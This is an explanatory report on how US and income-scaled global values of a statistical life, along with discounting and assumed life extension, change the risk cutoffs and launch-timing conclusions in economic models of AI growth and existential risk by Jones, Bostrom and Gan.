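# How US and global values of life change the conclusions of models of AI growth and risk

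## What do these models weigh, and where does a value of life enter?

Economists and philosophers who model advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether its likely benefits justify the chance that it kills many people, perhaps everyone. Their models weigh up to three quantities. Averted deaths are deaths from ordinary causes, such as cancer or heart disease, that AI-driven medicine would prevent or postpone. Consumption gains are the extra goods and services people would enjoy if AI made economies grow faster. Both count in favour of adopting AI. Catastrophe deaths, which count against it, are the expected deaths from an AI catastrophe, meaning its probability times the number of people it would kill.

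In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other ordinary causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year (own calculation). A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed all of the world's roughly 8 billion people would mean 80 million expected deaths (own calculation), about as many as ordinary causes kill in 15 months. This comparison is crude, because medicine might avert only some of the ordinary deaths and a death at 85 takes away fewer years of life than a death at 20.

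Bostrom counts years of life instead. In the simplest of his models, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once carries a probability δ that everyone dies immediately. Expected remaining life goes up if (1 − δ) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the launch is worthwhile for any δ below about 97 per cent. This threshold is a risk cutoff (δ*), the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which adopting AI is still worthwhile in a model. The cutoff is this high because of the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to the 40, it would be 33 per cent (own calculation).

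Bostrom uses no dollar figure here because he compares years of life with years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), studies an AI that might raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, might halve mortality, and might kill everyone. Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Higher consumption is in different units, so to include it he needs a rate of exchange between consumption and years of life.

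A model can weigh AI's risks and benefits without using a value of life. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who slows a leading AI lab so that safety research can catch up. In his scenario, one such policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the two results side by side without converting one into the other, so he needs no value of life. A reader who wants a single figure for the policy's net benefit has to supply the conversion.

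### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $10,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). It equals what a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut (here, $10,000 / 0.001).

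None of the 1,000 people has put a price on being alive, and few of them could raise $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives the same example with 100,000 people who pay $100 each, and adds that the result does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The VSL is therefore a price for small changes in risk, not a measure of a person's worth. The term misleads people often enough that EPA has proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction".

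Most of the evidence comes from labour markets, where economists estimate how much extra pay workers get for riskier jobs. The rest comes from surveys. EPA (2024), *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, bases its official figure on 26 estimates that run from $1.3 million to $30 million, with a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for 2025. Jones's round figure of $10 million is now rather low.

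A larger problem is the size of the risk. The regulations that EPA assesses typically cut a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million to a 1 per cent risk, which is ten times as large. He arrives at $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head, which he puts at about $85,000. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, has a different objection, which is that the calculation assumes the loss of all human life equals the sum of the individual losses. Jones had conceded something close to this in his earlier paper, where his planner treats the certain death of 10 per cent of the population and a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equally bad. He notes that many people would not, which could justify lower cutoffs.

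### From a life to a year of life

AI might lengthen lives as well as end them, so Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. He starts from a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live and a VSL of $10 million. Dividing $10 million by 40 gives a value of $250,000 per life-year. His calibration puts US consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones bases his analysis of whether to adopt AI on this life-value ratio, v ≈ 6.

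The ratio can exceed one because people value their average dollar of consumption far more than their last. The first dollars buy food and shelter, while the last ones buy things that are easy to do without. Someone who pays for safety gives up some of those last dollars to reduce the risk of dying and losing all their consumption.

Jones uses v to compare a risk of death with a rise in consumption. In his simplest model, running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the annual risk of extinction times v is no greater than the growth rate the AI delivers. If v is 6, a 1 per cent risk is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so growth of 10 per cent is enough to justify it, but a 2 per cent risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent, and the same growth is too low.

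Jones's ratio of six depends on dividing the VSL by 40 remaining years of life. According to EPA, this method assumes that the VSL is the sum of the discounted values of the remaining years and that every year has the same value. EPA does not recommend the method because some studies contradict these assumptions. Evidence on how the VSL changes with age is mixed, with some studies finding a peak in middle age, others a rise and others no clear pattern. Jones also leaves out discounting at this step. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, the same $10 million implies about $430,000 per year of life and a ratio of about 11 (own calculation). The ratio also depends on the consumption figure. Jones's 2025 paper uses $56,000 per person and values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 years of consumption, which gives a ratio of 4.5 when spread over 40 years (own calculation).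 The same US VSL is therefore compatible with ratios from about 4.5 to 11.

### Utility, curvature and the ceiling

The ratio of six describes an American at today's level of consumption. To judge a future in which people are ten or a hundred times richer, Jones needs a utility function, a formula that assigns a level of wellbeing to each level of consumption c. He uses the standard one in macroeconomics and adds a constant, ū:

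u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature parameter γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them if γ = 1 (log utility) and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so u(c) is also what a year of life is worth in units of utility. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, turns it into dollars. Dividing again by c turns it into years of consumption:

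v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The VSL enters the model through ū. Jones measures consumption in multiples of today's US average, so c = 1 now, and chooses ū so that v = 6 at c = 1. This gives ū = 6 for log utility and ū = 7 for γ = 2. Evidence about small risks sets the height of the utility curve, and the curve's shape then determines the value of large changes. This is more careful than multiplying $10 million by the risk, but the result depends heavily on the shape.

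The two curves match at today's level of consumption but differ at nearly every other level. The table gives the utility of one year of life at various levels of consumption (own calculations from Jones's functions).

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's US average | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.0 |

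With γ = 2, the function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. As consumption c grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches 7 but never exceeds it. Economists call such a function bounded, whereas log utility has no ceiling. Infinite consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is for an average American now, and doubling consumption would give half of that improvement. Houlden's (2024) summary for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, points out that higher curvature lowers the ceiling further, to 6.5 when γ = 3.

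The ceiling matters because Jones adopts AI whenever expected welfare with it, (1 − δ) times welfare if all goes well, exceeds welfare without it. The risk cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if no catastrophe occurs).

Bostrom's 97 per cent has the same form, 1 − 40/1,400, with both figures in years. A pure consumption gain can be represented by an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once but leaves lifespans unchanged, in a world that would otherwise stay as it is. With γ = 2, refusing gives a utility of 6 a year for certain and accepting gives 7 if everyone survives, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent (own calculation). Jones's full model also includes ordinary growth, which lowers the cutoff because people who refuse the AI get richer anyway. With log utility (γ = 1), the cutoff is 100 per cent, so any chance of survival justifies the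 gamble. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses γ above 1.

### Three ways to price lives around the world

The six, the seven and the $10 million all describe Americans, while a cure for cancer or an extinction would affect everyone. A model of the whole world can value lives in at least three ways. The US value for all puts every life in the world at about $10 million, extending EPA's domestic practice of using one figure regardless of age or income. The income-scaled value adjusts the US figure to each country's income using an income elasticity, ε, the percentage change in the value of a life when income changes by one per cent. Chevalier notes, for instance, that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with incomes. The equity-weighted value multiplies the income-scaled value by an equity weight, which counts a dollar for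 more when it goes to a poorer person. The weight's exponent, η, sets how much more.

The choice can change the inputs greatly. With an elasticity of 1, scaling by income values a life in a country with a tenth of US income at $1 million instead of $10 million (own calculation). An equity weight can offset some or all of that difference.

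## How large are the US and the income-scaled values?

DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gets its $14.2 million by taking the $9.1 million for 2012 from DOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) and adjusting it for inflation and growth in real incomes. The 56 per cent rise (own calculation) therefore contains no new evidence about how people trade money against risk.

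The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) separately reaches almost the same number. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million per death averted in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. HHS bases this range on a literature review by Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt, who found suitable values between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. HHS then updates those values for changes in prices and real earnings.

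EPA bases its figure on 26 older estimates, all of which it used in a 1997 report to Congress. Of these, 21 come from studies of extra pay for risky jobs (wage-risk studies) and five from surveys. EPA's figure for 2022 is $10.7 million, compared with DOT's $12.5 million.

The best US wage-risk studies use a complete government count of fatal injuries at work, and their average risk is about one death a year per 25,000 workers. At that level of risk, a VSL of $10 million corresponds to only $400 a year in extra pay (own calculation). Researchers must separate this amount from everything else that affects wages, which helps explain why the estimates vary so much.

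The higher official figures do not necessarily raise Jones's life-value ratio. HHS estimates that a 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left to live. Dividing $14.1 million by 40.7 gives about $346,000 per life-year, or 6.2 times the $56,000 of annual consumption in Jones's 2025 paper. The low and high HHS estimates give ratios of 2.9 and 9.4 (own calculations). But HHS discounts future years at 3 per cent, which reduces the 40.7 years to 23.1 and raises the value of a life-year to $611,000, about 11 times consumption.

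Newer evidence supports the larger life-year figure. The economist Kip Viscusi estimates the value of a discounted life-year directly from labour-market data instead of dividing a VSL by remaining years. Using death rates by industry and occupation, he finds $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3 per cent interest rate (abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Solum 2026, *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*). That is 11 to 14 times Jones's consumption figure (own calculation).

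### Changes to US practice in 2025 and 2026

US agencies did not lower their central values in these two years, although one stopped applying its value to a large group of deaths. An executive order (White House, 2025) directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and reinstate the 2003 version. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. HHS kept updating its VSL as before, from $13.6 million in Kearsley (2025), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, to $14.1 million a year later.

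In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew that policy on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports.

EPA made the most important change in January 2026, when it announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Reducing these two pollutants accounts for most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. The announcement came with EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on combustion turbines. EPA said its earlier analyses had given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public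 Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026).

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for these benefits for decades, and that compliance costs are uncertain too. EPA still reports the costs in dollars and discusses their uncertainty in six lines. The reply seems strong, because uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range, but omitting the benefit from a sum that includes the costs has the same effect as setting it to zero.

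Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollback, the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the savings EPA expects.

EPA has not lowered the VSL itself. On its guidance page, updated two weeks after the turbine analysis, it still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for every analysis that quantifies reductions in mortality. The official US values available for a model of AI therefore still range from EPA's figure to about $14 million. Jones's $10 million is about 30 per cent below the upper end (own calculation).

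### Benefit transfer

Most countries have no reliable VSL of their own. Few of them collect data on workplace deaths that are good enough for a wage-risk study, and many have no good surveys either. Economists therefore start from a US figure and adjust it for income, a procedure they call benefit transfer:

foreign VSL = US VSL × (foreign income / US income)^ε.

Ethiopia is a useful example because its income is so far below that of the US. *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations* (Hammitt, 2017) puts output per person at about $600 in Ethiopia and $42,000 in the US, a ratio of 1 to 70. The table starts from a US VSL of $10 million, which is 238 years of US income (own calculations).

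| Income elasticity (ε) | VSL in Ethiopia | In years of Ethiopian income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.2 million | about 2,000 |
| 1 | $143,000 | 238 |
| 1.5 | $17,000 | 28 |

Moving from 0.5 to 1.5 divides the value by 70. The last column follows from dividing both sides of the formula by foreign income:

foreign VSL / foreign income = (US VSL / US income) × (foreign income / US income)^(ε − 1).

If ε is 1, the exponent on the right is zero and the income term drops out. The dollar value of an Ethiopian life is then one seventieth of the American value, but it is the same multiple of income. An Ethiopian and an American would give up the same share of their income for the same small cut in risk. The poorer person would give up a larger share if ε were below 1 and a smaller share if it were above 1.

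The life-value ratio behaves the same way if consumption is the same fraction of income in both countries and people have the same number of years left to live. Jones's ratio of 6 for an American would be about 50 in Ethiopia at an elasticity of 0.5, still 6 at 1, and 0.7 at 1.5 (own calculations). The two conditions hold only roughly. According to Hammitt, a 45-year-old has about 30 years left in Ethiopia and 36 in the US, so spreading the VSL over remaining years would raise the Ethiopian ratios by about a fifth (own calculation).

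The scaled value also depends on how income is measured. Per person, US output is about 20 times Vietnam's, but US household consumption is about 30 times Vietnam's, because in Vietnam government provides more of what people consume and investment takes a larger share of output. At an elasticity of 1, scaling by output gives a Vietnamese VSL of $500,000, and scaling by household consumption gives $333,000 (own calculation). Hammitt does not think theory settles which measure is right.

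### Estimates of the elasticity

The largest body of evidence comes from two related analyses by Viscusi and Clayton Masterman. They pooled 953 VSL estimates in the earlier analysis, drawn from 68 labour-market studies, 43 covering the US and 25 covering 13 other countries or territories. They regressed the logarithm of each VSL on the logarithm of the sample's average income, so the coefficient on income is the elasticity. They also included each estimate's standard error because journals tend to publish high values more readily than low or negative ones, and this bias is clearest in imprecise estimates.

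The elasticity within the US was 0.72 before this correction and 0.52 after it. Outside the US it was 1.08 before and 1.10 after, with a corrected 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.25. An elasticity of exactly 1 could not be rejected outside the US, and the paper used 1 to transfer a US value of $9.6 million to 189 countries. The resulting values range from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda.

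The foreign studies had a higher average VSL than the US studies, $15.6 million compared with $13.0 million, although the people in them had lower incomes. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to foreign researchers who treat US results as a benchmark and publish estimates close to them. If they are right, the raw foreign values are unreliable estimates of what people in those countries would pay to reduce their risk of death.

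The regression also gives each article its own intercept, which removes differences in average VSL between articles. The elasticity of 1.1 therefore comes from income differences within articles, and mostly within countries, because wage-risk studies usually cover only one. Using it to compare Ethiopia with the US assumes that income has the same effect between countries as within them, which may be true but which this regression does not test.

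Surveys can cover countries that lack good labour-market data. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed 1,145 estimates from surveys of what people in 27 countries would pay for a lower risk of death. The average income elasticity was 1.05 when income was the only explanatory variable, and about 0.7 once they controlled for respondents' age and the kind and size of the risk.

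Masterman and Viscusi found that the elasticity differs between poor and rich countries. It is about 1.0 where the VSL is below $2 million or annual income is below $3,212 per person, and about 0.55 in richer countries, though for benefit transfer they prefer 0.85 for the richer group. Scaling the US VSL to a poor country's income covers both ranges, so it uses both elasticities. For a country with an income of $620 per person, the result is about $140,000 if the upper elasticity is 0.85 and about $390,000 if it is 0.55, compared with $107,000 at a constant elasticity of 1 (own calculations).

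The survey data are also relevant to Jones's use of the US value for a 1 per cent risk. In Masterman and Viscusi's regressions, a risk reduction that is 1 per cent larger goes with a VSL that is about 0.4 per cent smaller. If that pattern held over a wide range, a risk reduction ten times as large would go with a VSL about 60 per cent smaller (own calculation). Some of the effect may come from respondents who give too little attention to the size of the numbers, so it would be unwise to apply this adjustment mechanically.

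Other estimates vary widely. The survey paper's review includes elasticities of 0.2 to 0.6 among respondents in China, 0.7 to 1.3 in a meta-analysis for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 1.4 to 2.0 in a comparison between countries. Urvashi Narain and Chris Sall, writing for the World Bank, recommended 1.2 in low- and middle-income countries and 0.8 in high-income ones. HHS assumes 1.0 when it projects how the US value will grow as Americans get richer.

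### The case for higher elasticities in poor countries

Economic theory favours elasticities at the upper end of this range. In the standard model, which Hammitt sets out, a person with wealth w survives the year with probability s. Their utility is ua(w) if they live and ud(w), the value of leaving a bequest, if they die. The VSL is

VSL = [ua(w) − ud(w)] / [s × ua′(w) + (1 − s) × ud′(w)].

The numerator is the gain from surviving, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar. Greater wealth increases the numerator, because money is more useful to a person if they survive than if they die. It also reduces the denominator, because each dollar matters less to a richer person.

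The fall in the denominator alone would make the elasticity equal to the person's relative risk aversion, which is the curvature γ in Jones's utility function. The numerator also rises, so the total elasticity must be greater. Hammitt cites one review that puts typical estimates of risk aversion at 2 or more, and another that considers anything from about 0.5 to 2.5 reasonable. If risk aversion is 2, an elasticity of 1 is too low and the income-scaled values for poor countries are too high. The US elasticity estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 fit the model only if people are much less averse to risk than most financial studies suggest.

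Hammitt and Robinson, who also argued for higher elasticities in poorer countries, proposed a floor to keep the results plausible. A person's VSL should be at least the present value of their future income or consumption, since they must be alive to have it. A 45-year-old Ethiopian with 30 years left to live and an income of $600 a year can expect $18,000, or about $12,000 if future income is discounted at 3 per cent. The $17,000 from an elasticity of 1.5 is close to this floor, but an elasticity of 2 gives $2,000, about three years' income, which is far below it (own calculations).

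However, the floor is an extra assumption. Hammitt shows that the standard model allows a VSL smaller than a person's wealth if they value a bequest nearly as much as their own consumption and survival adds little else. This seems unlikely for most people, so an elasticity of 2 over the whole income range from the US to Ethiopia is hard to defend, though the evidence does not exclude 1.5.

### A world average

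Extinction would kill people in every country, so a model of it needs a value of life averaged over the world's population. The table combines values for the four World Bank income classes with their approximate populations in 2015. The class values in the columns for 0.52 and 1 come from Viscusi and Masterman. The column for 1.5 and the world averages are this report's own calculations.

| Income class | People (billions) | ε = 0.52 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
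|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.64 | $931,000 | $107,000 | $11,000 |
| Lower-middle | 2.93 | $1.9 million | $420,000 | $88,000 |
| Upper-middle | 2.59 | $3.3 million | $1.2 million | $440,000 |
| High | 1.19 | $7.8 million | $6.4 million | $5.2 million |
| World average | 7.35 | $3.3 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |

At an elasticity of 1, the average life in the world is worth about $1.6 million, a sixth of the US value of $9.6 million. Starting from Jones's $10 million gives $1.7 million, and starting from the current HHS figure gives $2.4 million if relative incomes are the same as in 2015 (own calculations). Those incomes have changed somewhat, and the class values are averages that don't weight countries by size, so the world average is accurate to perhaps one significant figure.

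High-income countries have 16 per cent of the people in the table but 63 per cent of the total value at an elasticity of 1, and 82 per cent at 1.5. Low-income countries have 9 per cent of the people and less than 1 per cent of the value at either elasticity (own calculations). If the US value were used for everyone, each group's share of the value would equal its share of the population.

The US starting value matters about as much as the elasticity. The World Bank and the OECD have used survey-based starting values of $3.8 million at an income of $37,350 and $3.0 million at an income of $34,661, respectively. These equal 102 and 87 years of income, compared with 172 for the US labour-market value (own calculations), so the same elasticity would produce results roughly half as large relative to income. Governments have often used even lower figures. The UK transport ministry used a VSL of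 $2.3 million in 2015, while benefit transfer from the US gave $7.4 million. In Colombia, the corresponding figures were close, at $1.1 million and $1.2 million.

### Thin data and ability to pay

The evidence is weakest for the poorest countries, where the adjustment is largest. Of the 13 places outside the US in the labour-market data, all but India and Pakistan are high-income economies. Robinson, Hammitt and Lucy O'Keeffe found 17 surveys in a review of valuation studies in low- and middle-income countries, and Masterman and Viscusi added the usable estimates from nine of them to their own data. Only 7 per cent of the estimates in the combined data came from lower-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. The $107,000 for the poorest class is therefore an extrapolation beyond both datasets.

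Adjusting for income alone also leaves much of the variation between populations unexplained. Life expectancy, health, family support and religion may all affect what people would pay for safety, and Hammitt finds that theory does not determine whether some of these factors raise or lower that amount. For example, better health in later life makes survival more attractive but also gives people more to spend their money on.

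The missing data from the poorest countries has little effect on the world average. Raising the low-income value from $107,000 to $390,000 would add only about $25,000 to an average of $1.6 million (own calculation). Middle-income countries affect the average much more because they contain three quarters of the world's people. The surveys cover them better, with 31 per cent of Masterman and Viscusi's estimates coming from upper-middle-income countries. But the missing data would be a serious problem for a policy that mainly affects the poorest countries.

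A deeper objection is that income scaling treats the ability to pay as the worth of a life. An Ethiopian may want to survive as much as an American does but be able to offer only a seventieth as much money. The usual reply is that the VSL describes a trade-off people make within their own budgets. If Ethiopia's government valued each statistical life at $10 million, or almost 17,000 years of average income (own calculation), it would have to fund safety measures with money its citizens would rather spend on food or schools.

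This reply is convincing when the people who gain the safety also pay for it, but weaker when someone else pays or when one group imposes a risk on another. EPA acknowledges that a benefit-cost test ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. In Jones's models, a few companies and governments would decide whether to take the gamble, while people in every country would bear the risk. The income-scaled value describes what those people could pay to avoid the risk but poorly measures what they would lose, so some economists add an equity weight.

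US agencies do not adjust the value of a life for income differences among Americans either, although the estimated income elasticity of that value within the US is well above zero. HHS does raise its value over time because it expects Americans to become richer, and its central value reaches $15.6 million by 2035. Extending US practice to the rest of the world could therefore mean using one value for everyone alive today, or a value that varies with income.

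## Which conclusions stay the same when one value prices both kinds of death?

Conclusions about AI that weigh deaths against deaths are the same whether a model prices a life at $10 million or $1 million. A short derivation shows why the price cancels out.

Let V be the value of a person's remaining life without AI. If AI succeeds, this value rises by a proportion a, to V × (1 + a). If AI causes a catastrophe, which has probability δ, the person dies and the value falls to zero. Adopting AI is worthwhile if

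(1 − δ) × V × (1 + a) > V.

V appears on both sides, so it cancels, provided that the same V applies to the lives AI would save and the lives it might end. The risk cutoff is

δ* = a / (1 + a).

If every year of life has the same value, a is the years gained divided by the years the person would have had left anyway. For someone with 40 years left who would gain 10 more, a is 0.25 and the cutoff is 20 per cent (own calculation).

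In an example from Jones, the same number of people, N, join the population each year, each lives for LE years, and a year of life has utility u(c). He doesn't discount the future, so expected welfare is (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c). If AI doubles LE, a is 1 and the formula gives a cutoff of 50 per cent, which matches Jones's answer. Suppose lifespans would rise from 100 to 200 years. At $250,000 per life-year, a life is worth $25 million without AI and $50 million with it, and a 50 per cent chance of $50 million is worth $25 million. At $25,000 per life-year, the two lives are worth $2.5 million and $5 million, and the cutoff is still 50 per cent (own calculation).

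The discount rate does not cancel in the same way. In Jones's main model, AI halves annual mortality from 1 per cent (m₀) to 0.5 per cent (m₁). If consumption stays constant, the cutoff in that model is

δ* = 1 − (r + m₁) / (r + m₀),

where r is the discount rate minus the birth rate. With Jones's standard r of 1 per cent, the cutoff is 25 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if r is zero, and to 91 per cent if r is −0.45 per cent, a value he uses to represent a planner who cares a lot about future generations (own calculations). A negative r means that births add future lives faster than discounting shrinks their weight. So a change in r of less than one and a half percentage points can more than triple the cutoff, while a tenfold change in the value of life leaves it where it was.

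### Delaying AI by a year

The same cancellation applies to a choice that governments are more likely to face: whether to delay AI so that researchers can make it safer. During a delay, people die whom AI-driven medicine would have saved, but the delay also saves lives if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Bostrom's daily figure implies about 62 million deaths a year from ordinary causes. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025 and a world population of around 8.2 billion, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. If AI could avert all ordinary deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce extinction risk by 62/82, or about 0.76 percentage points, to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed. The threshold would fall to 0.38 points if AI could avert only half of ordinary deaths (own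 calculations).

To see what happens to the price, let D be the number of ordinary deaths in a year, f the fraction of them that AI could avert, N the world's population and Δ the reduction in extinction risk. The delay costs f × D × V and saves Δ × N × V. These are equal when

Δ = f × D / N.

D / N is the world's annual death rate. The table shows the result at $10 million per life, $1 million, and the income-scaled world average of $1.6 million (own calculations, with f = 1).

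| Value of a life | Cost of a year's delay | Benefit of cutting extinction risk by one point | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $620 trillion | $820 trillion | 0.76 points |
| $1.6 million | $99 trillion | $131 trillion | 0.76 points |
| $1 million | $62 trillion | $82 trillion | 0.76 points |

The lower the starting risk, the larger the share of it that a year of research must remove to justify the delay. If AI launched today had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the research would need to remove about 1.5 per cent of that risk. If the chance was 5 per cent, the research would need to remove 15 per cent of the risk, and if it was 0.5 per cent, even removing all of the risk would not justify the delay (own calculations).

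AI would not end all ordinary deaths as soon as it launched, because new treatments need trials and then take time to reach people. Delaying the launch by a year would still lead to about one year's worth of avertable deaths, but they would happen later. For example, if cures arrived ten years after launch, the delay would move them from year ten to year eleven.

A more serious problem is that 0.76 comes from counting deaths instead of years of life. If AI-driven medicine gives each person it saves another 10 years, and a catastrophe takes 40 years from each victim, the break-even falls to 0.19 points (own calculation). But if the medicine would give everyone the same very long life, a person who dies just before it arrives loses about as much as a person who dies in a catastrophe, and the break-even returns to roughly 0.76. The price of a life-year cancels in both cases, so the results differ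 because of how much the medicine is assumed to extend life.

### How long a life AI would give

Bostrom's models count years of life, so they don't use a US or global dollar value. The formula above gives his cutoff of 97 per cent when a is 34 (1,360 years gained divided by 40).

These cutoffs can still differ between countries, but only because people have different numbers of years left to live. By Hammitt's figures, a 45-year-old has about 30 years left in Ethiopia and 36 in the US. If AI added 20 years to each of their lives, the cutoff would be 40 per cent for the Ethiopian and 36 per cent for the American (own calculation). Neither cutoff depends on the value of a statistical life, which may be 70 times as high in the US.

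Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that all years count equally, first by letting life after AI be better as well as longer. Only the ratio of the quality of life after AI to the quality before it matters, so this step also needs no price on life, though it does need a judgement about how much better life could get. Assuming that quality doubles is generous by the standards of Jones's utility function with γ = 2, in which even infinite consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better. A doubling would have to come mostly from health or something else that consumption does not capture.

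He then discounts future years, at 3 per cent in his middle case, and allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once, although the cutoff for a doubling is exactly 50 per cent if all years count equally. Studies of how people value length of life suggest that x years are worth about x^0.74, which lowers the cutoff to 40 per cent (own calculation).

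The table shows how these assumptions change the cutoff for a person with 40 years left to live. The first three rows come from Bostrom, and we calculated the last three from his formulas.

| Assumption | AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | AI raises it to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Life after AI is ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |
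| 3% annual discounting | 44% | 15% |
| Extra years count for less (x^0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| Discounting, and extra years count for less | 35% | 11% |

The cutoff ranges from 11 per cent to nearly 100 per cent even when the value of a life stays the same. Discounting has the largest effect on the 1,400-year case because most of those years are centuries away.

None of these figures is a recommendation. Bostrom told a reader that the 97 per cent shows only how high the risk can be before life expectancy falls, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also said he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

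### When to launch

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Let P be the probability of catastrophe at a given moment and s the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting a little longer removes risk at a rate of P × s. The cost of waiting is that people die at a rate m₀ and lose their chance, 1 − P, of a very long life. A small credit, m₁, offsets part of this cost, because people live through the waiting time too. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

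P × s = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁, or P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

Each term is a rate at which people lose or gain the same long life, so multiplying every term by the same price would not change the conclusion.

With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, s is 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent (own calculation). In the model, the best policy is to launch at once if the risk is already below 19 per cent, and otherwise to wait until it falls to that level. The table gives some of the delays that Bostrom reports for the case without discounting.

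| Annual safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

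(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little. Discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the delays. For example, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, it changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

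The delays in the table are probably too short because of how Bostrom sets m₀. To give people an average of 40 years left, he assumes everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number (own calculation). Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so the average person can have 40 years left even though fewer than 1 per cent of people die each year. The actual death rate is the better input for a decision about waiting a few years, since it determines how many people would die before the launch.

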